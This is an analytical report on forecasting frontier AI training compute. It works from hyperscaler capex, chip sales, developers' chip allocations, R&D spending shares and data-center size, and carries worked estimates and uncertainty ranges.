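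Epoch AI therefore estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, or 12 million if they start after two. A constant delay lowers operating capacity but leaves its growth rate about the same, while a change in the delay affects both. If the industry had cut the delay from two quarters to one, a third more capacity would have been running at the end of 2025 without any extra chips.

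Payment can come before or after delivery. During the second half of 2025, the value of assets Microsoft had received but not yet paid for rose by about $16 billion, a quarter of its capex in that period. Epoch AI's capex series counts such purchases only when Microsoft pays. Contracts give an earlier signal. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capex guidance for the year, although these cover several years and include energy as well as hardware.

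Companies pay for buildings even earlier, since they can't install servers until a building is ready. Buildings therefore take a larger share of capex when spending is growing. If every $65 of equipment needs $35 of buildings, paid for a year ahead, buildings take 35% of capex at constant spending. If equipment purchases grow 70% a year, buildings take 48%, because the company is paying for the buildings that will house next year's larger purchases.

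If the company then plans to stop growing, it cuts construction first. Its capex growth drops from 70% to 37% while its equipment purchases still grow 70%, and those purchases level off a year later. Real projects overlap more than this, but a forecaster who sees capex growth slow should check whether construction or equipment caused it before lowering a forecast of next year's computing power.

### When prices rise

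Higher prices also raise capex without adding computing power. The clearest example is Amazon, which added $20 billion to its $200 billion forecast for 2026 because of memory prices. If the whole increase reflects higher prices, Amazon is paying 10% more for the same equipment. The increase accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the four largest companies' combined guidance between January and October.

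Price increases could cancel some of the benefit of better chips. If equipment is 65% of capex, a 15% rise in its price adds about 10% to the total. A company whose capex grew 70% would have increased its real purchases by only 55%, and at 45% better performance per dollar its new capacity would grow 2.2 times instead of 2.5. This calculation assumes the 45% does not already include the price rise. Epoch AI's price data cover the AI chip or module but not the rest of the server, and most models are listed at a single price throughout, so much of the recent increase would not appear in the data.

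Klein reported in November 2026 that GPUs and memory were in short supply and that most of the extra data center spending was going to a handful of manufacturers, including Nvidia, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Developers who rent GPUs are also paying more; Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price had risen about 30% during the year.

Some spending on memory does buy useful capability that H100-equivalents leave out. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the amount of work the world's chips can do when running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But the larger figure describes how well chips serve models to users, so it is a poor substitute for the smaller one in a forecast of training runs.

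### When to use chip sales instead

Chip sales are a better measure than capital spending of how much computing power already exists. They exclude warehouses and buildings, and they include chips bought by companies other than the hyperscalers. In its ownership data, Epoch AI also attributes some jointly owned data centers to the technology company behind them. One example is Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta's capital spending omits most of the cost of building it.

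The chip data have weaknesses too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two, and its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. Because the Nvidia estimates start from revenue, a price increase that Epoch AI missed would make the estimated number of chips too high. The data also cover only past sales, whereas companies publish spending guidance up to a year ahead. A forecaster can use guidance for the coming year and then check it against chip sales as they come in.

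In 2026 that check gives reason for caution. The five companies' capex roughly doubled in the first nine months compared with a year earlier. With 45% better performance per dollar, growth in new capacity should have risen to about 2.9 times a year. In October, Epoch AI found no such acceleration. Its data showed a possible slowdown, though it was not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July. Expensive memory, construction for later years and a lull before Rubin could each explain why the extra spending has not yet produced faster growth in computing power. Only the construction and the lull would lead to a catch-up in 2027.

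## From computing power to training runs

A growing world stock of chips leads to larger training runs only if frontier developers get access to the chips and use them for training. Outsiders know far less about either of these than about chip sales.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model, usually for customers), no matter who owns the chips. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which also explains the method. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

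| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The central estimates for 2025 add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. Epoch AI's lower estimate of the worldwide total, which assumes slower installation, is 12 million. Slower installation would also reduce the figures for Google and Meta, so the five developers would still have slightly less than half.

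Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from the company's disclosure that its data center capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. It assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and calculates the number of chips from the power draw of each type of server. As a check, it also converts OpenAI's 2025 compute bill of $16.3 billion into chips at market rental prices, which gives 1.64 million. Neither estimate is likely to include the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as 25%.

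The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. That figure is plausible because the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity was supposedly 74% of OpenAI's. This difference could be because Anthropic rents many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google, and because much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year.

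For Google, the hard part is dividing up a fleet that serves many purposes. The company owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which roughly 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that Google Cloud used about half of its machine-learning compute that year. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, since businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud, and 57% of the internal half:

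0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind therefore gets an estimated 46% of Google's fleet, with a 90% interval from 32% to 67%. Much of the rest goes to outside cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to Google's advertising, search and other products. If Google raised DeepMind's share from 46% to 67%, DeepMind would have almost 50% more computing power with no change in capex.

Meta has no comparable cloud business, but it runs large recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. It has good reason to keep buying chips for them because they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses about 52% of Meta's running chips, with an interval from 33% to 81%, but calls the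 estimate rough. Meta has also signed contracts to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and those chips appear in the suppliers' capex instead of its own.

### When the room for faster growth runs out

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the leading developers cannot outgrow the rest of the industry for long. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's had tripled in 2025. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and keep quadrupling while the world total keeps tripling. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and after five years reaches

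0.20 × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 0.84

or roughly 80%, as You puts it. Room runs out sooner if other developers grow as quickly. Starting from the 38% that all five held at the end of 2025, the same growth rates lead to 80% by the middle of 2028.

From then on, developers' computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's, unless capex accelerates. If performance per dollar improves by 45% a year, capex would have to grow 2.8 times a year for the amount of computing power added worldwide to quadruple annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, AI capex would have to reach $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $7.6 trillion in 2029, around 7% of world output. You thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Slower growth for the developers is more likely. Their share would stop growing by a factor of 1.33 a year, and the product of the growth factors would fall from about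 3.3 to 2.5 a year.

You does not predict a sudden halt. Even if capex stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers can keep training new models on a fixed number of chips.

The argument depends on the gap between the two growth rates, and that gap is uncertain. The table's central estimates support the argument, since the five developers' combined capacity grew 4.2 times in 2025. But Epoch AI had little evidence for Google's and Meta's allocations in 2024, and even the estimate for OpenAI depends on the method. Estimating OpenAI's capacity from compute bills instead of power gives 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and growth of only 3.2 times in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI's share would take about a decade to double. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because the spending method has to infer year-end capacity from annual totals.

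The developers would also probably have to outbid other users to reach 80%. The remaining chips run recommender systems, open-weight models, image and video generators and other applications, and many of these uses are profitable. Growth could therefore slow before 2028.

### What developers pay

Developers' compute spending provides more recent evidence. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of that year. If its fourth-quarter spending only matches the third, it will spend about $29 billion in 2026, up from $6.8 billion in 2025.

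Revenue has made this possible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic's compute spending has grown with its revenue, staying at 55% to 60% of it this year. Debt lets Anthropic spend more, as the financing of its TPUs showed.

Where prices have risen, bills are growing faster than capacity. From October 2026 Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably equal to about 280,000 H100s. This is $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for a three-year contract in August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because buyers pay extra for immediately available capacity, but it shows that a developer could triple its spending on new contracts without getting more chips.

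Long-term commitments are a weaker guide to spending over the next few years than their size suggests. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed more than $895 billion in commitments in an amended filing in November 2026. Most of that is for infrastructure, and about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, which averages about $107 billion a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, it would pass that level in less than a year, so the commitments are closer to a minimum than to a forecast. OpenAI's plans are less firm. The company raised its long-range compute target by 43% in five months, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

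### How much goes to final runs

Besides final training runs, R&D compute spending covers experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending of about $7 billion using press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion.

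It then estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle values give around $400 million, the low values $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion. Including the other models brought the total to roughly $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, the share would be 7%.

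Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these sums with the cost of the models the companies released about a quarter later. They calculated each model's cost as

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

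and ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilization, price and, where a company had not published enough detail, the number of operations. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, though this is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether companies that follow the leaders use more of their compute on final runs, as they might if they need fewer experiments.

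These are all shares of spending. Final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of computation is probably larger than their share of spending.

### Why GPT-5 needed a smaller run than GPT-4.5

The share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If that share had stayed constant, spending on final runs would have risen by 80%. Instead, OpenAI very likely trained its next flagship model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5.

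The reason was a change in training method. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then improve it in post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

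OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training problems and time. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI chose a smaller model and spent more on the research around it.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

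The case also helps explain why the long-run trend in training compute looks faster than the calculated one. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, but most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest training run and the run that produces the best model therefore need separate forecasts.

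### Customers or research

Developers must also decide how much compute to use for serving customers. About 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D in 2024, and about half did in 2025. Anthropic's share was probably around 60% in 2025, based on reports cited by Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models that year.

Demand from customers could push these shares down further. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI find that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A developer short of chips can raise prices or limit use, but serving customers brings in revenue to buy more chips.

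*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, includes the opposite forecast. In its supplement, Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027 and the leading company's share to grow about 1.5 times a year, which gives that company 3.4 times as much compute each year. He then projected how it would use that compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
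|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |

Monitoring uses the rest. The shift to experiments follows from the scenario's assumption that AI does most of the research by then. Research labor becomes abundant, so computing power for experiments limits progress, and the company delays releasing its best models to customers. Dean calls this part of the forecast an exploratory best guess.

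Dean's totals have held up well. He projected that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, almost exactly what OpenAI paid, and $40 billion in 2026, somewhat less than OpenAI planned. The allocation of compute has so far moved in the opposite direction from his projection. He expected customers to take 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025, and at OpenAI they took about half. But he projected most of the shift for 2027, and there are early signs of it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. That value is measured at the prices customers pay, so it is only weak evidence of how large a share of OpenAI's chips the agents occupy.

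Dean's 40% for training runs in 2024 is consistent with Epoch AI's $500 million for final runs, because his category covers training of every kind. All training came to $3 billion of a bill of about $7 billion, or a little over 40%, while final runs alone were about 7%. For a budget of $50 billion, the broad definition gives $20 billion and the narrow one gives $3.5 billion.

### From a yearly budget to final runs

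OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 shows how much these shares matter. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. It assumes that between 40% and 70% of the budget goes to R&D, a range that allows customers to take somewhat more than in 2025 or almost as little as in 2024. It also assumes that final runs take between 10% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, and 23%, as at MiniMax:

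- Low case: $50 billion × 0.40 × 0.10 = $2 billion
- High case: $50 billion × 0.70 × 0.23 ≈ $8 billion

With the same total budget, allocation makes a fourfold difference. The result covers all of OpenAI's final runs in the year, so the largest single run would cost less.

From $500 million in 2024, spending on final runs doubled each year in the low case and quadrupled in the high case. The historical growth rate for training costs, 2.4 times a year, is between the two, so even a forecaster who knew OpenAI's exact compute budget could not tell whether its training runs were growing faster or slower than before.

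The lower half of the range seems more likely. The high case's 23% comes from a much smaller company with an expensive video model, and using Z.ai's 12% instead would lower that case to $4.2 billion. The true figure could also be below the low case, because OpenAI's final-run share may have dropped below 10% with GPT-5. The budget may be out of date too, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

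### The largest data center as a check

The size of the largest data center limits training runs regardless of budget. Developers do much of their largest training at a single site, where fast connections let the chips work together. Outsiders can track construction through satellite images and company statements.

The computing power of the largest sites grew nearly fourfold a year between September 2024 and the middle of 2026, close to the trend in training compute. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis opened in September 2024 with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027.

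A two-month run on 1.1 million H100-equivalents, at 30% of their peak speed for 16-bit operations, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 85 times as many as GPT-4's training used. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, the run would cost $3.2 billion.

OpenAI's known sites are smaller. In September 2026, Epoch AI judged OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, less powerful than Amazon's in Indiana, which had roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents. If Abilene is the largest site OpenAI can use, a two-month run there would cost less than $2 billion at the same price. Spending $8 billion on final runs in 2026 would take at least four such runs, or about two at the price Google is paying SpaceX. That is possible, since OpenAI releases several models a year, but the need for multiple runs is another reason to doubt the high case.

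The limit applies only to runs that stay at one site and last a known time. A developer can exceed it by training for longer or connecting several data centers. Post-training is easier to spread out than pre-training, because much of it is generating answers, which separate sites can do in parallel. As post-training takes a larger share of the compute, the size of a single site will limit total compute less.

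A large site also doesn't guarantee a large training run. SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, and a developer may use its biggest site to run experiments or serve customers. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.
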